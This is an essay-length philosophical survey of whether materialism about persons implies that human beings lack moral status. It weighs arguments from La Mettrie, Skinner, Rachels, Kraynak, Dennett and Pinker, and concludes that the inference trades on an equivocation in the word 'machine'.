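# Materialism about persons and the moral status of human beings

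## What materialism says about persons, and what moral status is

Materialism about persons is the view that a human being is wholly physical, a body and brain that obey the same laws as all other physical things. Some critics of materialism, and a few materialists, conclude that if this is true, human beings do not matter morally in the way people ordinarily suppose. They reason that a machine is also a physical thing obeying physical laws, and nobody can wrong a machine, so nobody can wrong a human being either. Whether this follows depends on exactly what materialists claim and on what it is to matter morally.

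### What the materialist claims

Philosophers also call the view physicalism. Some prefer the newer word because physics now includes things, such as gravity, that are not matter in the old sense of inert stuff. Most treat the two as synonyms, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001).

The slogan is that everything is physical. Taken bluntly that looks false, since the world contains marriages, melodies and courts of law. Materialists don't deny any of these. They hold that such things either are physical or depend wholly on what is physical, and the usual tool for stating the dependence is supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The American philosopher David Lewis illustrated this with a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, yet there is nothing to it except dots and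 gaps, and no two pictures can differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. According to the materialist, minds stand to physics as the symmetry stands to the dots. An exact physical copy of the whole world would already contain every pain, belief and friendship in this one. (The picture, note, really is symmetrical.)

Supervenience alone is probably too weak to define materialism. A dualist could accept it by holding that mental facts are a separate, non-physical sort of fact that the physical facts necessitate. Requiring every property to be identical to a physical property looks too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, whose legal power over lower courts is not a property known to physics, though nobody thinks the court refutes materialism. Another difficulty is that creatures with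 very different bodies might share a type of mental state. The exact definition remains in dispute, but a looser one is enough for the question of human worth, namely that everything about a person is physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts.

Substance dualists deny this because they think a person is or has an immaterial soul. Property dualists deny it too. They grant that a human being is a physical object but think it has nonphysical mental properties.

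### Explaining a thing and abolishing it

Suppose neuroscientists fully explain what happens in a person who is in pain. A reductive materialist will say that pain exists and is a brain process, much as lightning exists and is an electrical discharge. An eliminative materialist about pain will say that pain never existed, just as demonic possession never existed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives examples of both outcomes from the history of science. Physicists who identified light with electromagnetic radiation overturned many beliefs about light, but they did not conclude that light was unreal. Scientists dropped demons from their account altogether, because nothing in the modern theory of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to count as what the demonologists were talking about.

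Early eliminativists often claimed both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. Richard Rorty's 1965 paper, for example, seemed to make both claims. William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that one has to choose between them. W. V. O. Quine had thought there was no real difference, and perhaps for brain science there isn't. The difference is harder to dismiss in ethics, because a patient whose pain is a brain process is still in pain.

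A philosopher can also be an eliminativist about some things and not others, so the label is of little use unless we specify what they eliminate. The eighteenth-century materialist d'Holbach eliminated free will, David Hume arguably eliminated the self, and Paul Churchland has argued for eliminating beliefs and desires. Even a reductive materialist is an eliminativist about the immaterial soul. The British philosopher Derek Parfit was a reductionist about persons, holding that a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events.

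### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed academic philosophers in late 2020. Its *Survey Results* reports that 51.9 percent of the 1,733 who answered the question about the mind accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32.1 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. The survey went to philosophy faculty in six mainly English-speaking countries and to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 completed it. The figures therefore describe only the minority who chose to respond, from a professional community mostly trained in the analytic tradition.

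A further question asked about consciousness. PhilPapers put it to a random sixth of respondents and to anyone who volunteered for extra questions, and 1,020 answered:

| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Functionalism (what a mental state does defines it, whatever it consists of) | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory (conscious states are brain states) | 13.3% |
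| Panpsychism (consciousness is a basic feature found throughout nature) | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism | 4.5% |

Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and many chose something else. Functionalism doesn't require materialism, though people who accept one tend to accept the other. Even so, eliminativists about consciousness are clearly a small minority.

The survey also gives a rough check on whether philosophers think materialism abolishes morality. Of the 1,719 who answered a question on the nature of ethics, 62.1 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. The totals imply that at least about 180 respondents were both physicalists and moral realists, and the real number is likely a good deal higher. Laypeople seem less settled about whether consciousness is physical. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*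 (2025), participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

### Person, moral status, dignity, intrinsic

In everyday speech a person is any human being. Philosophers more often use the word for a being with certain abilities, such as being aware of itself over time, reasoning, and acting on reasons. In that sense a newborn is a human being but not yet a person, and an intelligent Martian would be a person but not a human being. Some writers use "moral person" for anything that has the highest moral status. If "person" had that meaning here, "persons have no moral status" would be a contradiction, and the definition alone would settle the dispute over materialism. The word is therefore used here in its descriptive sense, with ordinary adult humans as the clear case.

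A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the owner but not the car. Kant objected to cruelty to animals on the ground that it might lead people to mistreat other humans. That is a reason to spare animals for the sake of humans, so it gives animals no moral status. For utilitarians, a being counts morally when its welfare must be included in the sum that determines which action is best, and they need not speak of wronging it.

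Many philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest degree, full moral status, as mainly a very strong presumption against interfering with a being by killing it, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even where this would benefit others. Some philosophers also include a strong reason to help the being and to treat it fairly. These reasons apply to everyone. A parent has special duties to her own child, but the child's moral status gives even a stranger, human or not, a reason not to harm it.

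Dignity is the high and equal status that many moral and legal traditions attribute to all persons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Kant contrasted dignity with price, the kind of worth that allows a thing to be exchanged for an equivalent, and linked dignity to autonomy.

"Intrinsic" is the easiest of these words to misread, because it has two meanings. In the first, an intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, so any perfect duplicate has it too. A banknote and a flawless forgery have the same weight, colour and ink, but only the banknote is legal money, so being legal money is not an intrinsic property. In moral talk, however, people also use "intrinsic" to mean "for its own sake, whatever its usefulness". Someone might think that an infant matters for its own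 sake because it belongs to the human species, which is a fact about how the infant is related to other things. Below, "intrinsic moral status" means status that a being has in its own right, regardless of its usefulness. This definition leaves open whether such status can rest only on intrinsic properties in the first sense.

### Mattering, mattering more, mattering equally

People who defend human worth tend to treat three claims as one: that humans matter for their own sake, that they matter more than other animals, and that they all matter equally. Humans can matter for their own sake without mattering more than other animals, and they can matter more than other animals without all mattering equally.

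A utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal suffering, whoever suffers, agrees that humans matter and need not agree that they outrank dogs. She may still save the human from the fire first. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both think death costs a typical adult human far more than it costs a rabbit, and a bigger loss is a stronger reason to prevent it, even if human and rabbit have the same status. (McMahan thinks their status differs too, but on other grounds.)

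The claim that humans have higher moral status than other animals can conflict with the claim that all humans have equal status. If reasoning ability gives humans higher status than rabbits, it is unclear why more of it doesn't give a clever human higher status than a slow one. A common answer is that status has a threshold, and everyone above it has the same status, however far above it they are. Defenders of this answer must then explain why differences in ability above the threshold don't affect status when the difference at the threshold matters so much. Richard Arneson has pressed this objection, and it has no easy answer.

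The argument from materialism targets the claim that humans matter for their own sake. The claims of human superiority and equality both depend on that claim, but they need a separate defence even if it is true.

### What might give a being moral status

Philosophers have proposed several grounds.

- Sentience: a being matters because it can feel, or, on a narrower version, because it can feel pleasure and pain.
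- Desires or interests: a being matters because it wants things, or because its life can go well or badly for it.
- Rational agency: a being matters because it can set its own ends and act on reasons.
- Membership of a kind: a being matters because it belongs to a species or kind, usually one whose typical members are rational, even if it is not rational itself.
- Relationships: a being matters because it is somebody's child, say, or a fellow member of a community.

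None of these accounts of moral status fully matches common sense. Basing moral status on rational agency excludes infants, while basing it on sentience includes infants and most animals equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing account has fully explained how infants and people with severe cognitive impairments could have full moral status while most animals lack it. This difficulty has nothing to do with what humans are made of, so it would be odd to blame materialism for it.

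Some grounds of moral status, such as sentience and rational agency, are attributes of the individual, while others, such as kind membership and relationships, involve something outside the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* likewise separates accounts that rest status on individual attributes from accounts that reject this approach. McMahan's imaginary "Superchimps", chimpanzees with enhanced minds, illustrate the difference. Suppose they become a separate species, and one has an impairment that leaves it with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. The two animals might be alike in everything except species. If belonging to a cognitively sophisticated species confers full status, the impaired Superchimp has it and the ordinary chimpanzee does not. Anyone who finds that absurd is inclined to think status depends on what a being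 is like in itself.

### The argument in premises

The inference from materialism to human worthlessness can now go into numbered steps.

1. Persons are nothing but matter under physical law.
2. Machines are nothing but matter under physical law.
3. So there is no intrinsic difference between persons and machines.
4. Machines have no intrinsic moral status.
5. Whether a thing has intrinsic moral status depends only on what it is in itself.
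6. So persons have no intrinsic moral status.

Line 3 is supposed to follow from 1 and 2, and line 6 from 3, 4 and 5. The argument is equally strong if "persons" is replaced with "dogs", because nothing in it is specific to human beings. Anyone who accepts it should therefore also stop objecting to cruelty to dogs on the dogs' behalf.

Substance dualists reject premise 1, and property dualists reject its phrase "nothing but". Hylomorphists follow Aristotle in taking the soul to be the form that organises a living body, and they think a list of the body's matter leaves out what makes it a living human. Strong emergentists reject the phrase "under physical law" because they think complex systems such as brains acquire new causal powers that the physics of their parts does not determine.

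Reductive materialists accept premises 1 and 2 but dispute the step to 3. Two things can be made of the same ingredients and follow the same laws but differ in how their parts are arranged, and a thing's arrangement is as intrinsic to it as its ingredients. Compatibilists argue similarly that free and responsible action is possible even if earlier events cause every act under physical law. A judge and a thermostat can both obey physics while only the judge acts for reasons.

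Premise 4 looks less plausible for machines in general than for simple ones such as toasters. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that whole-brain emulations, computer systems that copy the causal structure of a brain, could merit moral consideration in their own right. In the PhilPapers survey, 39.2 percent of the 1,092 who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. A philosopher who rejects premise 4 can keep line 3 and reverse the argument by reasoning that, because persons matter, a machine with no relevant difference from a person would matter too.

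Those who base moral status on kind membership or on relationships deny premise 5. This causes the most difficulty for the relationship view. If a human infant's claim on others comes from sharing a community with them, a Martian outside that community has no such reason to spare the infant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone must respect moral status.

Eliminative materialists fit the scheme awkwardly. If there are no persons, premise 1 describes nothing, but the conclusion follows more directly, because what does not exist has no status. A reply to them has to show either that persons exist or that something worth caring about remains without them. Moral sceptics who think a purely physical world cannot contain moral status of any kind don't need the comparison with machines either. To answer them, a defender of human worth has to argue about morality itself, not only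 about how people differ from machines.

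## Who has argued from "humans are machines" to "humans have no special worth"

For nearly four centuries, writers have drawn conclusions about human worth from the claim that humans are machines, but hardly any materialist among them has accepted the whole argument. Most gave up something narrower than human moral status, such as the soul or superiority to animals. Those who state the argument in full tend to be opponents of materialism, who offer it as a reason to reject the view.

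### Clockwork animals and clockwork people

René Descartes believed that animals were automata whose movements all followed from the arrangement of their organs. He exempted human beings because he thought each of them had an immaterial mind joined to the body. As a dualist, he did not make the argument himself, but his account left the soul as the main difference between people and machines. Anyone who accepted his view of animals and then stopped believing in the soul had to decide what people were worth without it.

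His contemporary Thomas Hobbes rejected the immaterial mind outright, taking thinking to be motion in the brain and the will to be "the last appetite in deliberation". The political theorist Robert Kraynak, in an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), reads him as holding that people would be better off accepting that they are mortal machines without inherent dignity, since claims to a higher rank had fed vanity and religious war. *Leviathan* (1651) partly supports this reading, since Hobbes defines a man's worth there as his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. That comes close to the conclusion that humans have no special worth. But Hobbes reaches it through a theory of value that a dualist could also hold, because if worth is whatever somebody will pay, an immaterial soul has a price too.

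The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *Man a Machine* (1748) that human beings are machines, as Descartes had said of animals. Much of his evidence came from medical observation. He noted that opium, fever and hunger all change a person's character, and recalled a Swiss bailiff who judged leniently on an empty stomach but could send an innocent man to the gallows after a large dinner. He also listed animal hearts and muscles that kept moving after they were cut out, and took this as evidence that organised matter moves itself. He therefore called "soul" "an empty word" unless it meant the part of us that thinks, and thought humans differed from the most perfect animals by perhaps "a few more wheels, a few more springs".

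La Mettrie did not infer that people may treat one another as they like. He believed in a natural law, which he defined as a feeling that teaches us not to do to others what we would not want them to do to us. He thought animals had some of this feeling too, and cited a dog that cringed as if ashamed after biting its master. He wrote that a materialist who understood all this "will not maltreat his kind" and would pity the wicked as badly made people instead of hating them.

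La Mettrie's ethics has weak points. He suspected that the feeling behind natural law might be only fear for one's own purse and life, which would explain why a man behaves well without showing that anybody has a claim on him. He also described "the imbecile and the fool" as animals with human faces, and thought that people whom nature had favoured would seem to deserve more respect than the rest. These remarks cast doubt on whether humans matter equally, though he still held that they matter. Diderot shared much of La Mettrie's materialism but objected strongly to the moral conclusions he drew from it, which is hard to explain if materialism dictates an ethics.

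### Skinner, Lewis and "autonomous man"

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner explained conduct by the rewards and punishments in a person's surroundings, which left no role for an inner self that decides freely. His *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* replied to *The Abolition of Man* (1943) by C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer. Lewis warned that once people stopped believing in objective moral values and also learned to mould the minds of the next generation, the few who did the moulding would be guided only by their own impulses. Humanity's power over nature would then be the power of those few over everybody else.

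In a passage that Kraynak quotes in his President's Council on Bioethics essay, Skinner answered that science was abolishing only "autonomous man", and that "his abolition is long overdue". Skinner thought Pavlov's "How like a dog!" was a step forward from Hamlet's description of man, "How like a god!", though he added that man is much more than a dog.

The two men were partly arguing about different things. Skinner mostly used "dignity" to mean the credit people receive for acts whose causes nobody can see. Someone who loses that credit can still be hurt, and Skinner counted pleasure, non-aggression and the survival of the species as goods, so he almost certainly thought that people matter. Kraynak accuses him of contradicting himself by making man both the machine and the machine's master, but a machine can control other machines, just as a surgeon has a body and operates on bodies. Lewis's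 worry is harder to dismiss. On Kraynak's reading, Skinner also suggested that behavioural engineers could condition people to call different things good, and a science of conditioning can't determine which things the engineers should choose.

### Rachels and the animals

James Rachels, an American moral philosopher, based his argument on Darwin's theory of evolution rather than on physics. Linville (2000), in *A Defense of Human Dignity*, quotes his description of the traditional doctrine of human dignity as "the moral effluvium of a discredited metaphysics". In *Created from Animals* (1990), Rachels argued that evolution removes the doctrine's two main supports, the beliefs that God made humans in his image and that only humans are rational. He thought evolution takes away the reasons for believing that humans have special worth, though it doesn't entail that they lack it.

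Rachels proposed deciding how to treat any individual by its own characteristics, whatever its species. On this view, an animal that can suffer has a claim against people who would hurt it. Rachels therefore agrees that humans have no special worth, but he concludes that more beings matter morally, whereas the argument from materialism implies that none do.

Others accept that humans are kin to animals but still hold that humans are superior. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's ally, wrote that knowing man to be "one with the brutes" in substance and structure would not lessen our reverence for him, because only humans have rational speech and can build up experience over generations. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor thought that such appeals beg the question. He argued that reasoning serves human purposes just as climbing serves a monkey's, so anyone who measures worth by reason has already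 assumed the human point of view.

Linville replies by distinguishing two types of property. An "excellence property" makes something a better example of its own kind, as speed does for a falcon. A "great-making property" makes its owner more valuable than anything that lacks it, and Linville thinks moral agency, the capacity to understand and act on moral principle, is one of these. He also objects that Taylor's standard would make God worth no more than a sparrow, since sparrows have no use for omnipotence. This objection won't persuade a reader who doubts that even a God would deserve worship, and it doesn't show that moral agency has special value. But although Linville is writing in a journal of Christian philosophy, he bases human superiority on something humans can do, so a materialist who thinks that physical beings can be moral agents could accept his central claim without believing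 in a soul.

### Kraynak and Dennett

The fullest debate over the inference took place in the 2008 volume that contains Kraynak's essay. The volume came from the President's Council on Bioethics, which President George W. Bush had set up in 2001 to advise him on the ethics of biomedical research. The Council's reports appealed to dignity so often that readers kept asking what the word meant, and in 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept. The Council asked a mixed group of scholars what dignity meant, and its chairman, Edmund Pellegrino, told the President in his covering letter that they did not agree on an answer.

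Adam Schulman's introduction describes an elderly patient with early Alzheimer's disease who wants to stop taking his heart medicine to die sooner. One person may defend the choice as the more dignified way to die, and another may condemn it as incompatible with the equal dignity of all human life. A third may say that respecting the patient's dignity means leaving the decision to him.

Kraynak argued that the special moral status of human beings ultimately requires belief in a soul. His own view draws partly on Aristotle and partly on the Bible. He wrote that materialists deny the soul and then find that they need it. According to Kraynak, Hobbes must have assumed something like an immaterial mind, because he held that people create exact knowledge by freely choosing their definitions. Skinner, he argued, must have credited behavioural engineers with a "super-soul", because he let them remake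 human nature. The charge against Hobbes is weak, because Hobbes could answer that choosing a definition is the last appetite in a deliberation, like any other choice.

The third target was the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also contributed to the volume. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett had contrasted "cranes", explanations that rely only on material processes, with "skyhooks", which rely on miracles or immaterial causes. He wanted to use only cranes, and he described human reason as a by-product of mindless forces. Yet he also wrote that human minds differ enough from those of other species "even to make a moral difference", and he condemned slavery and child abuse. Kraynak concluded that Dennett had used a skyhook himself by bringing in a rational soul under another name.

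In *Commentary on Kraynak*, Dennett (2008) accepted that we have a soul, "but it's made of lots of tiny robots", a motto he took from the headline of an Italian newspaper interview. The robots are cells such as neurons, which contain smaller robots such as motor proteins. Evolution has organised them into a system that keeps a body alive, moves it, perceives and, in humans, also reasons. Dennett therefore agreed that a rational soul sets humans apart, but disagreed about what it takes to have one. He expected that a better understanding of how these parts are organised would also explain why human minds are morally competent in a way that animal minds are not, much as biologists have already explained reproduction and metabolism. As a compatibilist, he saw no need to place freedom outside nature.

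Dennett was ruder about Kraynak's appeal to the Bible. Kraynak had written that certain verses of Genesis "show" that God gave humans the highest rank on earth. Dennett replied that his friend Sally, who he said was always right, had told him that dignity was a gift from space aliens. The reply is fair, since an authority that people don't recognise gives them no reason to change their minds. But it counts only against Kraynak's alternative to materialism and doesn't answer his criticism of materialism.

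Dennett's point about tiny robots answers at least the part of Kraynak's criticism about smuggling. Kraynak infers that Dennett assumes something like an immaterial soul because Dennett thinks human minds are importantly different, but this inference fails if a difference in organisation can be an important difference. Dennett's commentary doesn't explain why moral competence should give a being claims on others. A defence of dignity based on competence would also face the usual objection that infants lack it.

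In the President's Council on Bioethics' *Commentary on Dennett* (2008), Kraynak responded to Dennett's main essay by listing materialists from Lucretius to Ayn Rand who, he said, had drawn harsh or amoral conclusions. He called Herbert Spencer's Social Darwinism a logical conclusion of Darwin's science, but Dennett's humane liberalism a "blind leap of faith". Kraynak wrote that none of Dennett's liberalism "follows logically from his Darwinian materialism and it even contradicts it".

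### A contradiction or a gap

Kraynak makes two claims in that sentence, and they need different evidence. Materialism contradicts human dignity only if it rules out people having dignity. It fails to supply dignity if all the physical facts about people, taken alone, give no reason to think people have dignity. Similarly, a complete anatomical description of the human body fails to supply a law against assault, but nobody thinks it contradicts one.

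Kraynak needs a further premise to show that Dennett contradicts himself, such as that only a being with an immaterial soul can have dignity, or that only a being the universe was in some sense bound to produce can have it. Kraynak believes something like both. Dennett believes neither, so he disagrees with Kraynak without contradicting himself.

Kraynak's evidence doesn't establish the missing premise either. His list of harsh materialists shows only that some materialists were harsh. It omits La Mettrie, and it includes Darwin only because he "presumably" could not have objected to the strong dominating the weak. Hobbes's gloom stems in good part from his belief that people are selfish, a psychological claim that a dualist could share. Kraynak is also wrong that it is inconsistent to say that people have purposes but the universe has none. Every driver in a traffic jam has a destination,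 even though the jam itself does not.

He may be right that Dennett relies on the "moral capital" of Judaism and Christianity, if this means that modern ideas of dignity came largely from those religions. But people can keep an idea after giving up the beliefs that produced it, just as chemists can owe something to the alchemists without believing in the philosopher's stone.

Kraynak restated his case as a dilemma in *Justice without Foundations*, published in The New Atlantis. He says that Darwinians who take nature as their moral standard should end up as Social Darwinists and let the strong exploit the weak, while Darwinians who reject that standard have adopted human values without a foundation. The first half of the dilemma works only against someone who thinks that whatever natural selection favours is right, and a materialist need not think so. The theory of natural selection contains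 no judgement about whether the strong should exploit the weak. In the second half, Kraynak alleges only a missing foundation, not a contradiction. His evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that materialism does not by itself supply dignity.

Some of his targets would concede this point. Richard Rorty imagined a child wandering in the woods, the last survivor of a slaughtered nation, and said his own community's tradition was to take her in and clothe her again with dignity. He counted himself among the "free-loading atheists" who invoke this Jewish and Christian tradition without believing in its God. He saw no need for a deeper justification, so he has little to say to a community with a crueller tradition.

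Arnhart (2012), in *Kraynak's Nietzschean Attack on Darwinian Naturalism*, does offer a foundation: the sympathy that evolution has built into human beings. He points out that human rights groups win support with stories and pictures of cruelty and hardly ever with metaphysics, which is good evidence about what moves people. But Arnhart admits that the method fails with psychopaths and fanatics, and the fact that most people feel sympathy doesn't show that those who feel none are wrong.

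Arnhart makes a stronger argument from a passage in Kraynak's earlier book, *Christian Faith and Modern Democracy*. Kraynak writes that the biblical conception of dignity "does not necessarily support human rights", because such dignity is a matter of rank and leaves room for social inequality. If he is right, the biblical view also needs additional moral premises to support equal rights, so materialism can't be singled out for needing them.

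### Explaining dignity and replacing it

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works on neuroscience, faced a similar complaint in the Council's volume. In *Commentary on Churchland*, the Christian ethicist Meilaender (2008) describes her essay as tracing morality to the social cooperation that everyone needs to survive, and as treating moral education as a way to strengthen useful social values. He objects that a group may need one of its members to be willing to die for it, and cites Peter Geach's remark that bees need stings although the individual bee may die by stinging.

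Meilaender also thinks that training children in norms we find useful differs greatly from initiating them into norms that bind us too, even when we wish they didn't. He borrows Lewis's line about educators who undermine virtue and then expect it of their pupils: "We castrate and bid the geldings be fruitful." His main charge is that Churchland never explains what dignity is, or why people think a practice such as choosing a child's sex might offend against it even if it harms nobody. If he describes her fairly, she has explained why moral rules are useful but omitted what people are owed. Meilaender accepts that brain activity underlies thought, and he does not argue that the neuroscience rules out dignity.

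Leon Kass, the Council's first chairman, objected to the machine picture itself. In *Defending Human Dignity*, Kass (2008) lists the view of the human body as "a lifeless machine" among the threats to a proper human self-understanding. In an essay for the journal Azure, he attacked "soulless scientism", the faith that biology can give a complete account of human life, including love and moral judgment. He argued there that seeing and thinking are essentially immaterial because, unlike the eye and the brain, they do not take up space. This is too quick. Digestion does not take up space in the way the stomach does, but that is a poor reason to think digestion is more than a bodily process.

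The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the whole volume in "The Stupidity of Dignity," an essay in *The New Republic* arguing that bioethics hardly needs the word "dignity." Like Macklin, he relies on autonomy. He argues that nobody may interfere with another person's life, body or freedom, since everyone can suffer, do well, think and make decisions to at least the same basic degree. This principle is enough, in his view, to condemn the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment from poor black men with syphilis. He says dignity varies with the observer, and he doesn't share Kass's view that licking an ice cream in public is shameful. He adds that people willingly trade dignity away, for example when they agree to a colonoscopy, and that despots demand it for themselves.

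Most of these examples concern dignity in the sense of composure. A patient who agrees to a colonoscopy looks undignified during the procedure, but she keeps her full claim not to be killed, or experimented on without consent, and Kraynak was talking about that claim. Pinker says that "respect for the person" is what ultimately matters, a phrase his opponents could well have used. Still, he and Macklin show that one can give grounds for this respect without mentioning a soul. They also need the moral premise that beings with these capacities have claims on others, which cannot be established by brain scans.

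The theologian Paul Griffiths replied to Pinker in *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, published in First Things, and Commonweal highlighted his point that autonomy is no more straightforward an idea than dignity. Autonomy also covers fewer people than dignity does. Kass locates the basic dignity of patients in their "very being and vitality", so a doctor owes the same respect to someone who will never choose anything again. A defender of autonomy can often protect such a patient by appealing to her earlier wishes, and Macklin's list of capacities includes suffering as well as choice. But if the patient is permanently unconscious and left no wishes, the doctor cannot use her autonomy to determine what he owes her.

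## Whether being made of the same matter makes humans no different from machines

Dennett's answer to Kraynak relied on the idea that organisation can make an important difference between two physical things. The argument from materialism works only if that idea is false, because it starts from the fact that humans and machines share the same matter and laws and concludes that there is no intrinsic difference between them. That inference is invalid, and premise 4, that machines have no moral status, seems obvious only because the meaning of "machine" has changed during the argument.

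### Duplicates and jars

In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1922) gave the classic account of intrinsic value. He held that value is intrinsic when a thing's having it "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He contrasted this with a theory on which one type of human being is "better" than another if evolution tends to multiply it. On that theory, "better" is objective, because which type multiplies is a matter of fact. But it is not intrinsic, because under other circumstances the same type would do worse in the struggle for existence and would then be worse.

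Moore's definition implies that a thing cannot have intrinsic value in one setting and lack it in another, and that anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. Moore had goodness and beauty in mind. He claimed only that right and wrong have a fixed relation to some intrinsic value, not that they are intrinsic themselves. Premise 5 of the argument, that intrinsic moral status depends only on what a thing is in itself, therefore goes slightly beyond his principle by applying it to moral status.

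Suppose premise 5 is true. It then rules out a difference in status between two things that are exactly alike, and Moore was strict about "exactly". A loud sound and a soft one differ in intrinsic nature even if they differ in nothing but volume. So do two yellow circles if one has a red spot in the middle and the other a blue one. By that standard a woman and a toaster are nowhere near alike enough for the principle to apply. (Two women aren't either. Things that differ can still have the same value, but the principle gives no reason to think they must.)

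David Lewis made the idea of exact likeness more precise. Lewis (2010), in *Extrinsic properties*, lists shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic, and being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax, a crossroads in Oxford, as at least partly extrinsic. Eddon (2011), in *Intrinsicality and Hyperintensionality*, gives the definition behind such lists, on which a property is intrinsic if no two possible duplicates differ in it. Two things are duplicates if they share all their basic natural properties and their parts can be paired so that partners have the same basic properties and the same basic relations to the other parts.

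The requirement about relations is the one that matters here. Suppose the atoms in a living woman were matched in kind and number by a second collection, sorted by element into jars. Each carbon atom in the woman can be paired with one in the carbon jar that has the same mass and charge and obeys the same laws. But a carbon atom that sits between nitrogen and oxygen in one of her proteins is paired with one surrounded only by carbon, and no other way of pairing the atoms would remove all such differences. The woman and the jars are therefore not duplicates, so they differ intrinsically even though their ingredients are identical.

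An arrangement can be intrinsic to a thing even though it consists of relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) points out that many writers treat "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", and that this seems to be a mistake. Most people have legs longer than their arms, which is a relation between parts of the same body and involves nothing outside it. A living body does depend on its surroundings, because it would not keep its organisation for long without air and warmth. The same entry discusses a stretched rubber band, which has its shape only because of the forces pulling on it. If shapes are intrinsic, the band's shape is intrinsic whatever causes it, and the same is true of a body's organisation.

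Eddon thinks Lewis's definition fails, for reasons that do not help the critic of materialism. Being David Lewis seems to be an intrinsic property of David Lewis, yet a perfect duplicate of him would lack it, so the definition wrongly makes it extrinsic. The definition also counts any property that everything must have as intrinsic, including the property of being such that something heavier could exist. The arrangement of a woman's atoms is neither her identity nor something that everything must have. (Some philosophers apply the duplicate principle to "personites", person-like things that last for only part of a person's life, with much stranger results.)

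A dualist can accept everything so far. Dualists hold that the woman differs from the jars because she has a soul as well as an arrangement of matter, and the example doesn't refute that. Whether or not souls exist, the example shows that things made of the same ingredients and governed by the same laws can still differ intrinsically.

Materialism alone doesn't imply even the weaker claim that humans and machines have no intrinsic difference *that matters morally*. A critic who makes this claim would need some reason to think that a difference in organisation can never matter, and ordinary moral judgement offers none. Turning the woman into the contents of the jars would kill her. A materialist can say that this would be bad for her because she could no longer feel, think or want anything, without claiming that anything had left the room.

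### Three things called machines

In the widest sense, a machine is any physical system that runs according to physical law. A materialist has to agree that humans are machines in this sense. Oak trees, thunderstorms and the solar system are too, so calling humans machines in this sense means only that they are physical.

In everyday speech, a machine is usually something built for people to use, such as a dishwasher. Materialists have no reason to think humans are machines in this sense, since on their view nobody designed the species, and parents do not build their children to be used. Someone who believes that God made humans for a purpose is closer to seeing them as machines of this kind than a materialist is.

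The word can also mean a computer running a program, which one can copy exactly onto another computer. Whether humans are machines in this sense is an open scientific and philosophical question, and materialism does not answer it. A definition in Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, makes the gap easy to see. They call something a "natural automaton" if it meets three conditions:

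- It consists of an ordered set of causal powers.
- The facts about the past, together with the laws of nature, fix those powers.
- A Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, could compute all of them while working only on discrete quantities.

A materialist could accept the first two conditions for human beings and reject the third, because a physical process might not be computable in this way.

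Hanna and Kazim hold that human persons have dignity and are not natural automata, and they give seven arguments against what they call the mechanistic worldview, which includes both materialism and computability. One argument uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentences unprovable. Hanna and Kazim argue that people can know these sentences are true, so human mathematical knowledge cannot be mechanical. The usual reply is that people know this only if they also know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever system might describe their own brain. Hanna and Kazim also argue that people can do things for their own sake, whereas a machine only does what something else causes or programs it to do. This is true of machines such as dishwashers, but a materialist would dispute that it is true of every physical system.

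Their positive view is more useful to a materialist than these arguments suggest. They base dignity on capacities that belong to a living body, including consciousness, caring about things, and wanting some of one's own desires to win out over others. They reject materialism but don't bring in a separate soul. They grant that infants born without most of the brain lack dignity on this account, which many people will find hard to accept.

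Premise 4, that machines have no intrinsic moral status, looks safe because the examples that come to mind are toasters, cars and laptops, all of which are artefacts and some of which are computers. It looks less safe as a claim about law-governed physical systems in general, because those include dogs. "Humans are machines" is safest in this widest sense of the word, while premise 4 is safest in the two narrower senses. Relying on different senses of a word in one argument is a mistake that logic textbooks illustrate with an old example: the end of a thing is its perfection, death is the end of life, so death is the perfection of life.

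The critic could try to use "machine" in the same sense throughout. If it means any law-governed physical system, premise 4 implies that nothing physical has moral status, which a materialist will accept only after accepting the conclusion. If it means an artefact, humans are not machines. The version about computers is more interesting, because some materialists think the mind is a program running on the brain.

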